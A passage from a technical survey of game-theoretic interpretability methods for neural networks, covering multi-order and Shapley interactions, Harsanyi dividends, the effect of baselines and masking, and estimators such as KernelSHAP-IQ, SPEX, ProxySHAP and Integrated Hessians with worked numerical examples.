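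$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\},\ |S| = m}\bigl[\Delta v(i,j,S)\bigr].$$

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a face in which $i$ and $j$ are the two eyes. The interaction between the eyes depends on how much of the rest of the face is visible, and $m$ is the number of visible pieces other than the eyes.

In the three-patch example each pair has only two contexts, the empty one and the third patch:

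| Pair | $I^{(0)}$ | $I^{(1)}$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 23 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The averages equal the Shapley interaction index, and this is true in every game. The index gives each context of size $m$ the weight $m!\,(n-m-2)!/(n-1)!$. There are $(n-2)!/(m!\,(n-m-2)!)$ such contexts, so together they weigh $(n-2)!/(n-1)! = 1/(n-1)$, whatever $m$ is. Hence

$$I_{\text{SII}}(\{i,j\}) = \frac{I^{(0)}(i,j) + I^{(1)}(i,j) + \dots + I^{(n-2)}(i,j)}{n-1}.$$

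The Banzhaf interaction index weights every context equally, so middling context sizes get the most weight because they have the most contexts. With 12 players, the Banzhaf index gives 66% of the weight to contexts of 4, 5 or 6 players and 0.1% to the empty context, while the Shapley index gives each of the 11 context sizes about 9%. Comparing two networks by their Banzhaf interactions therefore mostly shows how they differ on half-masked inputs.

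Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, prove five properties of $I^{(m)}$. It is linear in $v$, and it is the same for $(i,j)$ as for $(j,i)$. It is zero if $i$ adds the same amount to every set it joins. Two interchangeable players have the same interaction with any third player. The fifth property, efficiency, is more complicated than these four.

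The paper also connects $I^{(m)}$ to information theory. Let $v(S)$ be minus the entropy of the prediction given the variables in $S$, so that $v$ rises as the prediction becomes more certain. (The paper defines $v$ as the entropy, but its proof needs the minus sign.) Then $\Delta v(i,j,S)$ is how much more information $i$ gives about the prediction when $j$ is known than when it isn't. If the prediction is the XOR of two random bits, neither bit alone gives any information about it, and the joint effect is +1 bit. If the two inputs are copies of a single random bit that determines the prediction, the second copy adds no information, and the joint effect is −1 bit.

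A pair's joint effects in different contexts of the same size can cancel when averaged. Suppose a game with four players has $U(123) = 6$, $U(124) = -6$ and no other dividends. Players 1 and 2 then have a joint effect of 6 when only player 3 is present, −6 when only player 4 is present, and 0 when both or neither are. So $I^{(m)}(1,2)$ is zero at every context size, although the pair interacts strongly. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, reduce this problem by plotting the median and quartiles of $\Delta v$ at each context size. They also argue that most earlier work lost information by using only absolute values. In one photograph of a shark, the pixel pairs with strongly positive joint effects lay mostly on the shark's body, while pairs with joint effects near zero lay mostly over the sea.

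### Adding the terms up to the output

To use these interactions for splitting a parameter update, we need them to add up to the output. Ren and colleagues prove this by first sorting the marginal contributions of single players in the same way. Let

$$\phi^{(m)}(i) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\},\ |S| = m}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

For $m = 0$ this is the independent effect, $\mu_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$. The Shapley value is the plain average $\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=0}^{n-1} \phi^{(m)}(i)$, by the same counting argument as for pairs. In the example, patch 1 adds 2 to the empty set, 5 or 2 to a single other patch, and 11 to both others. Averaging within each size gives 2, 3.5 and 11, and the average of these three values is the Shapley value, 5.5. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) represents the same information as a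 polynomial whose coefficient of $t^m$ is the total of the marginal contributions to sets of size $m$. For patch 1 the polynomial is $2 + 7t + 11t^2$.

**Marginal-contribution property.** The growth of $\phi^{(m)}(i)$ from one size to the next is the average interaction of $i$ with the other players:

$$\phi^{(m+1)}(i) - \phi^{(m)}(i) = \mathbb{E}_{j \neq i}\bigl[I^{(m)}(i,j)\bigr].$$

To prove this, we draw a random set $S$ of $m$ players and add a random further player $j$, which gives a random set of $m+1$ players. Player $i$'s marginal contribution is $v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})$ to the larger set and $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ to $S$, and the difference is $\Delta v(i,j,S)$. Drawing $j$ first and then $S$ from the remaining players gives the same distribution, so the average difference is the average of $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ over $j$. For patch 1, the rise from 2 to 3.5 is the average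 of 3 and 0, and the rise from 3.5 to 11 is the average of 9 and 6.

**Accumulation property.** Adding up these rises from zero gives

$$\phi^{(m)}(i) = \mu_i + \mathbb{E}_{j \neq i}\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} I^{(k)}(i,j)\Bigr].$$

**Efficiency.** The Shapley values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Replace each by its average over $m$, and insert the accumulation property:

$$v(N) - v(\emptyset) = \sum_{i} \mu_i + \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{n-1} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} I^{(k)}(i,j).$$

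A given $I^{(k)}(i,j)$ occurs once for each $m$ from $k+1$ to $n-1$, which is $n-1-k$ times. Collecting the copies and writing $m$ for $k$ gives the identity:

$$v(N) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i} \mu_i + \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{m=0}^{n-2} w^{(m)} I^{(m)}(i,j), \qquad w^{(m)} = \frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}.$$

With three patches, $w^{(0)} = 1/3$ and $w^{(1)} = 1/6$. The independent effects add up to 2. The interactions contribute 2 × (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2 from empty contexts and 2 × (9 + 6 + 6)/6 = 7 from contexts of one patch. The total is 2 + 2 + 7 = 11.

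The factor of 2 appears because the sum runs over ordered pairs, so 12 and 21 both count. The 2025 restatement by Deng and colleagues does not state this, and a reader who counted each pair once would get 6.5 instead of 11. The 2020 technical note gives the wrong upper limit for the sum over context sizes in the same formula.

If each pair is counted once, the weights are $2w^{(m)}$, which add up to 1. These are the weights of the Shapley-Taylor index with maximum group size 2, because $\frac{2}{n}\binom{n-2}{m}/\binom{n-1}{m} = 2w^{(m)}$. In the example, pair 12 gets 2 × (3/3 + 9/6) = 5, which is its Shapley-Taylor score. The efficiency identity is therefore the Shapley-Taylor decomposition with each pair's score split by context size, which is also why its single-player terms are independent effects and not corrected scores.

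The weights fall steadily as the context grows. With 12 players, $w^{(0)}$ is 1/12 and $w^{(10)}$ is 1/132, so an interaction of a given size contributes 11 times as much to the output in the empty context as in the context containing all 10 other players. A plot of $I^{(m)}$ against $m$ therefore doesn't show how much each context size contributes to the output.

The identity holds for every input, so subtracting one input's identity from another's splits the difference between their outputs. Ren and colleagues used this to compare images with their adversarial versions, which contain small changes designed to cause a misclassification. The $v(\emptyset)$ terms cancel because the fully masked images are the same. They also dropped the independent effects, arguing that a single pixel usually matters little, but this is an approximation because many small effects can add up. They then split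 the lost score by context size and concluded that attacks mainly change interactions in large contexts.

### Two meanings of "order"

Papers on multi-order interactions use "order" to mean the context size $m$. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* and *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* use it to mean the number of players in the interacting group. A second-order interaction in these two papers is any interaction between two players, while for Ren and colleagues it is the interaction between two players averaged over contexts of two more, which can involve four players at once.

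The double meaning may already have muddled accounts of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of a network's neurons at each step. Deng and colleagues (2025) describe theoretical work that interprets dropout as suppressing high-order interactions, while Sumiyasu and colleagues write that it regularises low-order ones. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives some support to both descriptions. It proves that large groups are less likely than small ones to survive dropout intact. It also measures interactions by context size rather than group size, and finds that small contexts supply most of the interaction and that dropout weakens the interaction in those contexts.

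### What a "high-order" value contains

The two notions of order are linked through the Harsanyi dividends. Each masked output is the sum of the dividends of all groups that are fully present. In $\Delta v(i,j,S)$, subtracting $v(S \cup \{i\})$ and $v(S \cup \{j\})$ removes every group that lacks $j$ or lacks $i$. Adding $v(S)$ puts back the groups that lack both, which the subtraction removed twice. Only groups containing both players remain:

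$$\Delta v(i,j,S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} U(T \cup \{i,j\}).$$

Now average over all contexts of size $m$. The dividend of $T \cup \{i,j\}$ counts whenever the random context contains all of $T$, and the chance of that is $\binom{n-2-|T|}{m-|T|}/\binom{n-2}{m}$, which simplifies to $\binom{m}{|T|}/\binom{n-2}{|T|}$. So

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{\binom{m}{|T|}}{\binom{n-2}{|T|}}\, U(T \cup \{i,j\}),$$

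where the coefficient is zero if $T$ has more than $m$ members. For 12 players, the coefficients of a group containing the pair are:

| Context size $m$ | The pair itself | Group of 3 | Group of 4 | Group of 7 | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

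Averaging a column over all 11 context sizes gives $1/(|T|+1)$, which agrees with the dividend form of the Shapley interaction index in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023).

The column for the pair itself is constant. If two patches add 3 whenever both are visible, regardless of everything else, their interaction is 3 at both $m = 0$ and $m = 10$. The lowest-order interaction, $I^{(0)}(i,j)$, contains only the pair's own dividend, while the highest-order interaction, $I^{(n-2)}(i,j)$, is the sum of the dividends of every group that contains the pair.

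In 2025, Deng and colleagues stressed that low and high orders describe the same pair in different contexts, not different kinds of pairs, but they also interpreted high-order interactions as capturing "global, long-range semantic relations". A large value at large $m$ doesn't establish this, because a purely local effect of two patches would produce it too. A change in $I^{(m)}$ as $m$ grows is better evidence, because only groups of three or more players can cause one. These groups may still be small, since the dividends of triples alone can make $I^{(m)}$ change linearly with $m$. If adversarial attacks on images change interactions in large contexts much more than in small ones, as reported, they must be changing the dividends of groups larger than pairs, though these groups need not span the image.

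Fixing the context size also differs from including each player independently with a fixed probability. If each of the ten other players is present independently with probability 1/2, the five who form a given group of seven with the pair are all present with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. If exactly five of the ten are present, chosen uniformly at random, that probability is about 0.004. *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2007) describes a standard class of indices, called cardinal-probabilistic, whose weights come from averaging over values of the inclusion probability. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices belong to this class. $I^{(m)}$ belongs only when $m = 0$ or $m = n-2$, because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 gives some weight to every context size. Theorems about the class therefore do not automatically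 apply to multi-order interactions.

### Purified components

Zhang and colleagues recognised the mixing in their technical note. With a context of two players $a$ and $b$, they point out, the interaction of $i$ and $j$ includes benefits from $\{i,j\}$, $\{i,j,a\}$, $\{i,j,b\}$ and $\{i,j,a,b\}$. As a remedy they proposed purified components, each of which covers groups of one size. They write these as $J^{(m)}$, but later papers use this symbol for interaction strength, and Ren and colleagues use a similar one for $w^{(m)} I^{(m)}(i,j)$. Let us write $P^{(t)}$ instead:

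$$P^{(t)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\},\ |T| = t}\bigl[U(T \cup \{i,j\})\bigr].$$

This is the average dividend of the groups made up of the pair and $t$ others. The dropout paper derives the same dividends recursively. It takes $\Delta v(i,j,T)$ and subtracts the dividends of all smaller groups within $T \cup \{i,j\}$ that contain the pair. If $T \cup \{i,j\}$ is an eye, for example, its dividend excludes whatever the pupil contributes without the rest of the eye.

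A context of $m$ players has $\binom{m}{t}$ subsets of size $t$, so

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \sum_{t=0}^{m} \binom{m}{t} P^{(t)}(i,j).$$

The technical note prints this binomial coefficient upside down, as $\binom{t}{m}$. That is zero for every $t$ below $m$, so the formula would reduce to $I^{(m)} = P^{(m)}$ and purifying would change nothing. The dropout paper has the coefficient the right way up and proves the formula. Solving for the purified components gives

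$$P^{(m)}(i,j) = \sum_{t=0}^{m} (-1)^{m-t} \binom{m}{t} I^{(t)}(i,j),$$

so that $P^{(1)} = I^{(1)} - I^{(0)}$ and $P^{(2)} = I^{(2)} - 2I^{(1)} + I^{(0)}$. In the three-patch example, $P^{(0)}$ is 3, 0 and 0 for the pairs 12, 13 and 23, and $P^{(1)}$ is 6 for each. The multi-order values at $m = 1$ were 9, 6 and 6, which made the first pair look special in the larger context. After purification all three pairs have the same value, the dividend of the triple they share.

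The formula also explains the argument about dropout. If dropout leaves 5 of 10 context players, $\binom{10}{t}$ becomes $\binom{5}{t}$, which keeps half of the part with $t = 1$, 22% of the part with $t = 2$, and 0.4% of the part with $t = 5$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dropout weakens the interaction as a whole by assuming that most of these parts have the same sign. Without that assumption, dropout can strengthen the interaction. For example, if $P^{(0)} = 3$, $P^{(1)} = -0.3$ and the rest are zero, the interaction is 3 − 3 = 0 with ten context players and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 with five. The general claim therefore depends on their experiments as well as the proof.

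Purified components average over many groups, which can easily hide a single important one. With 12 players, 252 groups of seven contain a given pair. When Deng and colleagues computed all the dividends for small networks trained on census and television-news tables, most were close to zero and only a few were large. The alternating sum also magnifies estimation errors. If each $I^{(t)}$ from $t = 0$ to 10 had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in $P^{(10)}$ would have a standard deviation of 4.3.

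Purifying can also make a simple game harder to interpret, because it brings back the dividends. In the game of 11 workers, the rule about lone workers affects the dividends of groups of every size. The multi-order interactions are easier to interpret. With a loss of 0.1 per pair, the interaction of any two workers is 1.9 in the empty context, −1.1 with one colleague present, and −0.1 in every larger context. The rule about lone workers affects only the first two values, and the last is the loss per pair.

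## Choosing the masked inputs and estimating the terms

The terms of a decomposition depend on how the analyst sets up the game. With more than about 25 players, they also depend on the estimation algorithm, because there are too many masked inputs to run the network on all of them.

### Players and outputs

Players can differ greatly even for the same kind of network. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used words for film reviews, sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles, and patches for photographs. Merging players turns the interactions between them into independent effects. If we merge patches 1 and 2 of the three-patch example into one player, that player scores 5 alone, patch 3 still scores 0, and the two have a dividend of 11 − 5 − 0 = 6. Independent effects now account for 5 of the output of 11 instead of 2. Any claim about how much of an output comes from interactions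 therefore has to specify the players.

Splitting the input into finer players also shrinks the individual scores. *OperatorSHAP* deals with networks that predict physical quantities from values on a grid, where halving the spacing along a line doubles the number of players. It multiplies each Shapley value by the number of players so that scores from a 32-point grid can be compared with scores from a 128-point grid.

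A text generator needs a rule that turns a whole answer into one number. Kang and colleagues recorded the model's answer to the full input, then measured the negative logarithm of that answer's perplexity after masking, which is higher when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity itself. Taking the logarithm can change whether inputs interact. Suppose including either of two sentences halves the perplexity from 8 to 4, and including both lowers it to 2. The sentences don't interact on the logarithmic scale, but on the original scale their interaction is 2 − 4 − 4 + 8 = 2.

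Classifiers have the same problem. If two patches each add 2 to the log-odds regardless of what else is present, their interaction in log-odds is zero. Their interaction in probability is +0.28 if the fully masked image has log-odds of −4, and −0.28 if it has log-odds of 0. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models of patient survival time. A standard model that is additive in the logarithm of the risk contains interactions once we express its output as a risk or a survival probability.

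### What stands for an absent variable

The baseline can change the sign of an interaction. Take a model that multiplies two columns, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and a row with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. Both columns average 2 over the dataset.

| Replacement for an absent column | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
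| The column's average | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Values from random rows, averaging the outputs | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

All three lines of the table use the same model. With fixed baseline values $b_1$ and $b_2$, the interaction is $(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2)$, so it is negative when the row is above the baseline in one column and below it in the other. In the last line, the two columns tend to rise together, with a covariance of 2. The average product over whole rows is then 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, which raises both $v(\emptyset)$ and the interaction by 2.

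A more basic objection is that masked inputs lie outside the training data. The network's output on a photograph with half its patches painted grey may be an accident of how the network extrapolates. Averaging over random rows doesn't avoid this, since it can combine a child's age with a judge's occupation. In text, masking can even change the meaning. In an example from Kang and colleagues, masking "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress" flips the sentiment from positive to negative.

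One response is to remove players without replacing them, which transformers allow because they accept inputs of varying length. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) removed tokens from the inputs to a language model and a vision transformer. This avoids grey patches, but a review with half its words missing is still an unusual input.

Another option is to learn the baseline. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) look for baseline values that leave few large dividends, reasoning that a poor baseline introduces patterns of its own. This is sensible if the network relies on only a few patterns. But an analyst who chooses the baseline this way can't present the small number of large dividends as a discovery about the network.

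Conditional sampling keeps masked inputs realistic by drawing the absent variables from their likely values given the present ones. It can create an interaction in an additive model, as in the earlier example of two equal columns, and it can also credit variables the network ignores. Suppose the model outputs only the first of those columns. In a row where both equal 5, knowing either column is enough to predict the output, so the unused column gets an independent effect of 5 and a Shapley value of 2.5. Langbein and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and describe averaging that ignores the present variables as "true to the model" and conditional sampling as "true to the data".

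For studying training, the first kind of averaging or a fixed baseline seems better, because under conditional sampling a step that changes only the weight on column 1 would also appear to change what the network has learned about column 2. With either of these choices, however, some of the measured interactions may describe behaviour on inputs the network will never receive, so it is worth repeating a measurement with a second baseline.

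### How many runs an exact answer needs

An exact computation of every term needs all $2^n$ masked outputs. At a thousand runs per second, this takes:

| Players | Masked inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| 25 | 34 million | 9 hours |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* compares estimators on 54 datasets and evaluates every masked input only in games with at most 25 players.

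Once the outputs are available, computing the dividends takes little work. The algorithm starts with the table of outputs and processes the players one at a time. For each player $i$, it subtracts the current entry for $S$ from the entry for $S \cup \{i\}$, for every $S$ without $i$. After the last player, the table contains the dividends. With 12 players, this takes 12 × 2,048 = 24,576 subtractions.

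Some terms need far fewer runs. The independent effects take $n+1$ runs, and the dividends of all pairs take another $n(n-1)/2$. For 100 players, 5,051 runs give all these terms with no estimation error. The same number of runs gives every pair's interaction in the largest context, where all other players are present. Terms that average over contexts of intermediate size, including the Shapley value itself, need the most runs.

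### Sampling

Permutation sampling estimates the Shapley values by averaging marginal contributions over a random sample of arrival orders instead of all of them. Each order takes at most $n+1$ runs and gives one marginal contribution for every player. These contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly, however few orders we draw.

The individual estimates converge slowly. In the three-patch example, player 1's contribution is 2 in three of the six orders, 5 in one and 11 in two, so its variance is 16.25. A standard error of 0.1 takes 1,625 random orders, and 0.01 takes a hundred times as many. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe two improvements. Antithetic sampling pairs each order with its reverse, so a player who comes early in one comes late in the other. For player 1, the order 1, 2, 3 gives 2 and its reverse gives 11, and their average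 of 6.5 is closer to the true 5.5 than either. Stratified sampling divides the orders into groups with similar contributions, for example by the player's position, and samples each group separately.

Interactions between pairs of players are harder to estimate than the Shapley values of single players. To estimate a pair's Shapley interaction index, permutation sampling uses only the orders in which the two players are adjacent. With 100 players, each order places only 99 of the 4,950 pairs next to each other, so it contributes to only 2% of the estimates.

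SHAP-IQ, an estimator from 2023, instead uses every run to estimate every interaction. It rewrites the index of a group $S$ as a weighted average of the outputs $v(T)$ over random sets $T$, where the weight depends on the size of $T$ and its overlap with $S$. With 100 players, each random masked input then contributes to the estimates for all 4,950 pairs. However, the noise depends on the size of the outputs, so adding 100 to every output makes the estimates much noisier even though it changes no interaction. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* proves an upper bound on the variance that grows with $n^{s-1}$ for groups of $s \ge 2$ players, so with 100 players the bound for triples is 100 times the bound for pairs. A later method, SVARM-IQ, reduces the noise by averaging separately for each combination of set size and overlap with $S$.

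### Weighted least squares

KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator of Shapley values, fits an additive model to a sample of masked outputs by weighted least squares, as Faith-Shap does. Rozemberczki and colleagues report that KernelSHAP has a small bias but much lower variance than an unbiased version, and that sampling each set of inputs together with its complement makes it converge about ten times faster.

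Fumagalli and colleagues extended the regression to the Shapley interaction index with an algorithm called KernelSHAP-IQ. It first estimates the Shapley values and subtracts the additive fit from the sampled outputs, then fits the pair scores to the remainder. In this second regression, a pair contributes minus half its score to each masked input that contains exactly one of its members, and nothing to the others. For patch 1 alone in the three-patch example, the additive fit is 5.5. The pairs 12 and 13 have scores of 6 and 3 and each has one member present, so the combined fit is 5.5 − 4.5 = 1, the value that k-SII gives. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the second regression recovers the index for pairs when there are at least four players. For larger groups, they conjectured this and checked it numerically.

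They tested the method on trained models with 8 to 16 players and on synthetic games with 20 and 40. It was more accurate than permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ on models of house prices and bicycle rentals. On 14-word film reviews it was about as good as SVARM-IQ for pairs and better for triples. A simpler variant, which fits groups of all sizes in one regression, often did better with few runs but doesn't converge to the correct values.

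Regression has to estimate all the scores together, so an ordinary regression needs at least as many masked inputs as there are unknown scores. With 100 players, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to score.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) built *shapiq*, a Python library that implements these estimators and includes 100 benchmark games. The most accurate estimator varied with the application, so one that is accurate on tabular data may not be accurate on text.

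Another way to save time is to share computation across many inputs. *OperatorSHAP* builds on FastSHAP, which uses a weighted least-squares loss to train a second network that produces all of an input's Shapley values in one pass. This works well for explaining thousands of predictions from a finished network. It is less suited to studying training, because every weight update makes the second network slightly out of date.

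### Exploiting sparse interactions

Longer texts are feasible only if most interactions are negligible, so that an algorithm can search for the important ones without listing the rest. SPEX does this with the Fourier transform of the game, which gives every group $T$ a coefficient $F(T)$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

A group's coefficient is added if an even number of the group's members are present and subtracted otherwise. If the only nonzero dividend is a 3 for one pair, it becomes four coefficients of size 0.75, for the empty group, each of the two players and the pair. A dividend of a group of $t$ players spreads over $2^t$ coefficients. A few dividends of small groups therefore still give a sparse set of coefficients, but a single dividend of a group of ten becomes 1,024 small coefficients.

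Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because they don't amplify noise, unlike the alternating sums in dividends. SPEX finds the Fourier coefficients first, then converts them to dividends or indices.

Its search works as follows:

1. Choose 256 masks with an algebraic pattern. A small transform of their outputs sorts all $2^n$ coefficients into 256 bins and gives the total in each bin.
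2. Repeat with the same masks after switching a chosen set of players from present to absent and vice versa. If one coefficient dominates a bin, the bin's total changes sign exactly when that coefficient's group contains an odd number of the switched players.
3. Treat the pattern of sign changes as a message in an error-correcting code, and decode it to identify the group.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the bins and search again, since removing one may reveal another.

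The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Butler and colleagues estimate that 100 players and groups of up to five require about 20,000 runs. By the same formula, 1,000 players require about 30,000. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX scales to inputs of about 1,000 players, the largest number reported for language models in this literature. On long inputs, its predictions of masked outputs were up to 20% more faithful than those of methods that score only single players. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

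ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs for the same accuracy. It relies on a second regularity, that when a group of inputs has a large interaction, its subgroups usually do too. Butler and colleagues took the groups with the largest Fourier coefficients for film reviews and captioned images and removed one member at a time from each. The smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks, fits an ensemble of small trees to the outputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full ensemble. The tests used reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, with models of up to 8 billion weights.

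The method does worse when the interactions aren't nested. In the extreme case of three-way XOR, the only non-zero Fourier coefficient apart from the constant belongs to the whole triple, so a tree's first split doesn't reduce the error or show which inputs to split on next. SPEX doesn't depend on such splits, because it assigns a triple to bins in the same way as any other group.

Both papers measure accuracy on masks that keep each player with probability one half. For a 400-word text, about 95% of such masks keep between 180 and 220 words. A high score is therefore evidence that the estimated game is accurate when about half the words are masked, but it is little evidence of accuracy when only three words are left. Independent effects and interactions in small contexts depend on those nearly empty inputs. Before using SPEX or ProxySPEX to estimate either, it is best to compare the estimated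 independent effects with the exact ones, which take only $n+1$ runs.

### Trees with a correction

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which differ from those of the network wherever the trees fit badly. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (May 2026) proposes ProxySHAP, which splits the game into two parts:

$$v = \hat v + (v - \hat v).$$

The game that the trees have learned is $\hat v$. Because the indices are linear, the interactions of $v$ are those of $\hat v$ plus those of the remainder. ProxySHAP computes the interactions of $\hat v$ exactly. Each leaf of a tree requires certain players to be present and others absent, and a formula gives the leaf's contribution to any group's index. A pair that never appears on the same path from root to leaf has an interaction of zero. The time for one group grows linearly with the size of the trees, while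 the time for ProxySPEX's Fourier step quadruples with each extra level of depth in the worst case. For the remainder, ProxySHAP uses the same weighted averages as SHAP-IQ, which are less noisy here because the remainder is smaller than the original outputs.

Across the 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. The correction improved estimates for pairs in small games, but with many players or larger groups its noise could outweigh the bias it removed. The paper recommends the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players. Games on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had about 60 to 72 players. There, the correction made the computation roughly ten times slower without improving the result. The uncorrected version works with more than 1,000 input variables.

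These results have two weaknesses. First, many of the models for tabular data were tree ensembles, which favours an estimator built from trees, although ProxySHAP also outperformed the other estimators on transformers and graph networks. Second, above 25 players, exact values were available only for games with a special structure, such as tree models, graph networks and synthetic games, so the CLIP evaluation instead measured how well the scores predicted the effect of inserting and deleting parts of the input. Nobody has checked the interactions of a language model on a 500-word text against exact values.

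### Models with a convenient structure

If the value function has a suitable form, the exponential sum can be computed without evaluating each context separately. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* uses functions that are linear in each (transformed) input when the others are fixed, and stores them as a tensor network, a chain or tree of small arrays. The total of a player's marginal contributions at every context size can then be computed from these arrays.

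Patch 1's totals in the three-patch example are the coefficients of the polynomial $2 + 7t + 11t^2$. Because the polynomial has degree 2, we can recover them by evaluating it at three points, which we do by scaling the other patches' inputs. At $t = 0$, 1 and −1 it equals 2, 20 and 6. The constant term is then 2, the middle coefficient is (20 − 6)/2 = 7, and the last is (20 + 6)/2 − 2 = 11. Weighting them by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding gives the Shapley value of 5.5. With $n$ players, each Shapley value takes $2n$ evaluations of the tensor network and each pair takes $4(n-1)$, so a pair among 12 players takes 44 evaluations instead of 4,096. Dividing each of a pair's coefficients by the number of contexts of that size gives $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ for every context size $m$.

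The calculation is exact for the tensor network, but applying it to an ordinary neural network requires first building a tensor network that approximates it. If the two networks' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every masked input, the Shapley values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ and the pair indices by at most $4\varepsilon$. For larger inputs, it is hard to verify that the $\varepsilon$ bound holds on every masked input. On standard tabular datasets, the method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy.

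The difficulty of computing the scores also depends on the shape of the tensor network. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) proves that Shapley-Taylor scores for groups of a fixed size are easy to compute in parallel when the arrays form a chain. For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. An efficient exact algorithm for the general case is therefore very unlikely.

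Another option is to build the network so that its interactions are explicit. An any-order neural additive model is a sum of small networks, each of which sees only a few of the inputs:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T} f_T(x_T).$$

With fixed baselines, a group has a non-zero dividend only if some component takes all its members as inputs. For a model of 12 columns with one component for every pair, computing all the dividends takes 66 × 4 = 264 evaluations of small components. However, the components are not themselves the dividends. If $f_{12}$ is the product $x_1 x_2$ from the earlier example and the baselines are the averages, it also gives the two columns independent effects of 2 and −2.

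Other questions about such a model can be hard even when its dividends are easy to compute. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study the search for the smallest set of inputs that, when fixed, guarantees a prediction however the others vary. Without interactions, the number of verification steps is proportional to the number of inputs. They prove that allowing interactions within groups of some fixed size makes the problem as hard as it is for general neural networks.

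### Second derivatives instead of masks

Derivatives offer a way to measure interactions without masking at all. The second derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$ measures how a small change in one input alters the effect of the other. Janizek (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, turned this into a decomposition called Integrated Hessians. It extends Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ and adds up each variable's effect along the way. Applying the procedure a second time to each variable's score gives, for two different variables,

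$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

Each variable also has a term $\Gamma_{ii}$ for the effect it has by itself. *Explaining Explanations* proves that all the terms add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The Integrated Gradients scores add up to the same difference, and each score is the sum of one row of $\Gamma$ terms.

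The Integrated Hessians terms nevertheless differ from dividends. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so $\Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = 3/4$. The terms $\Gamma_{11}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$ are also 3/4, which makes a total of 3. Half the output therefore counts as the columns' own effects, although neither column produces anything without the other when the baseline is zero. This means Integrated Hessians can't be used to compute the independent effects defined earlier.

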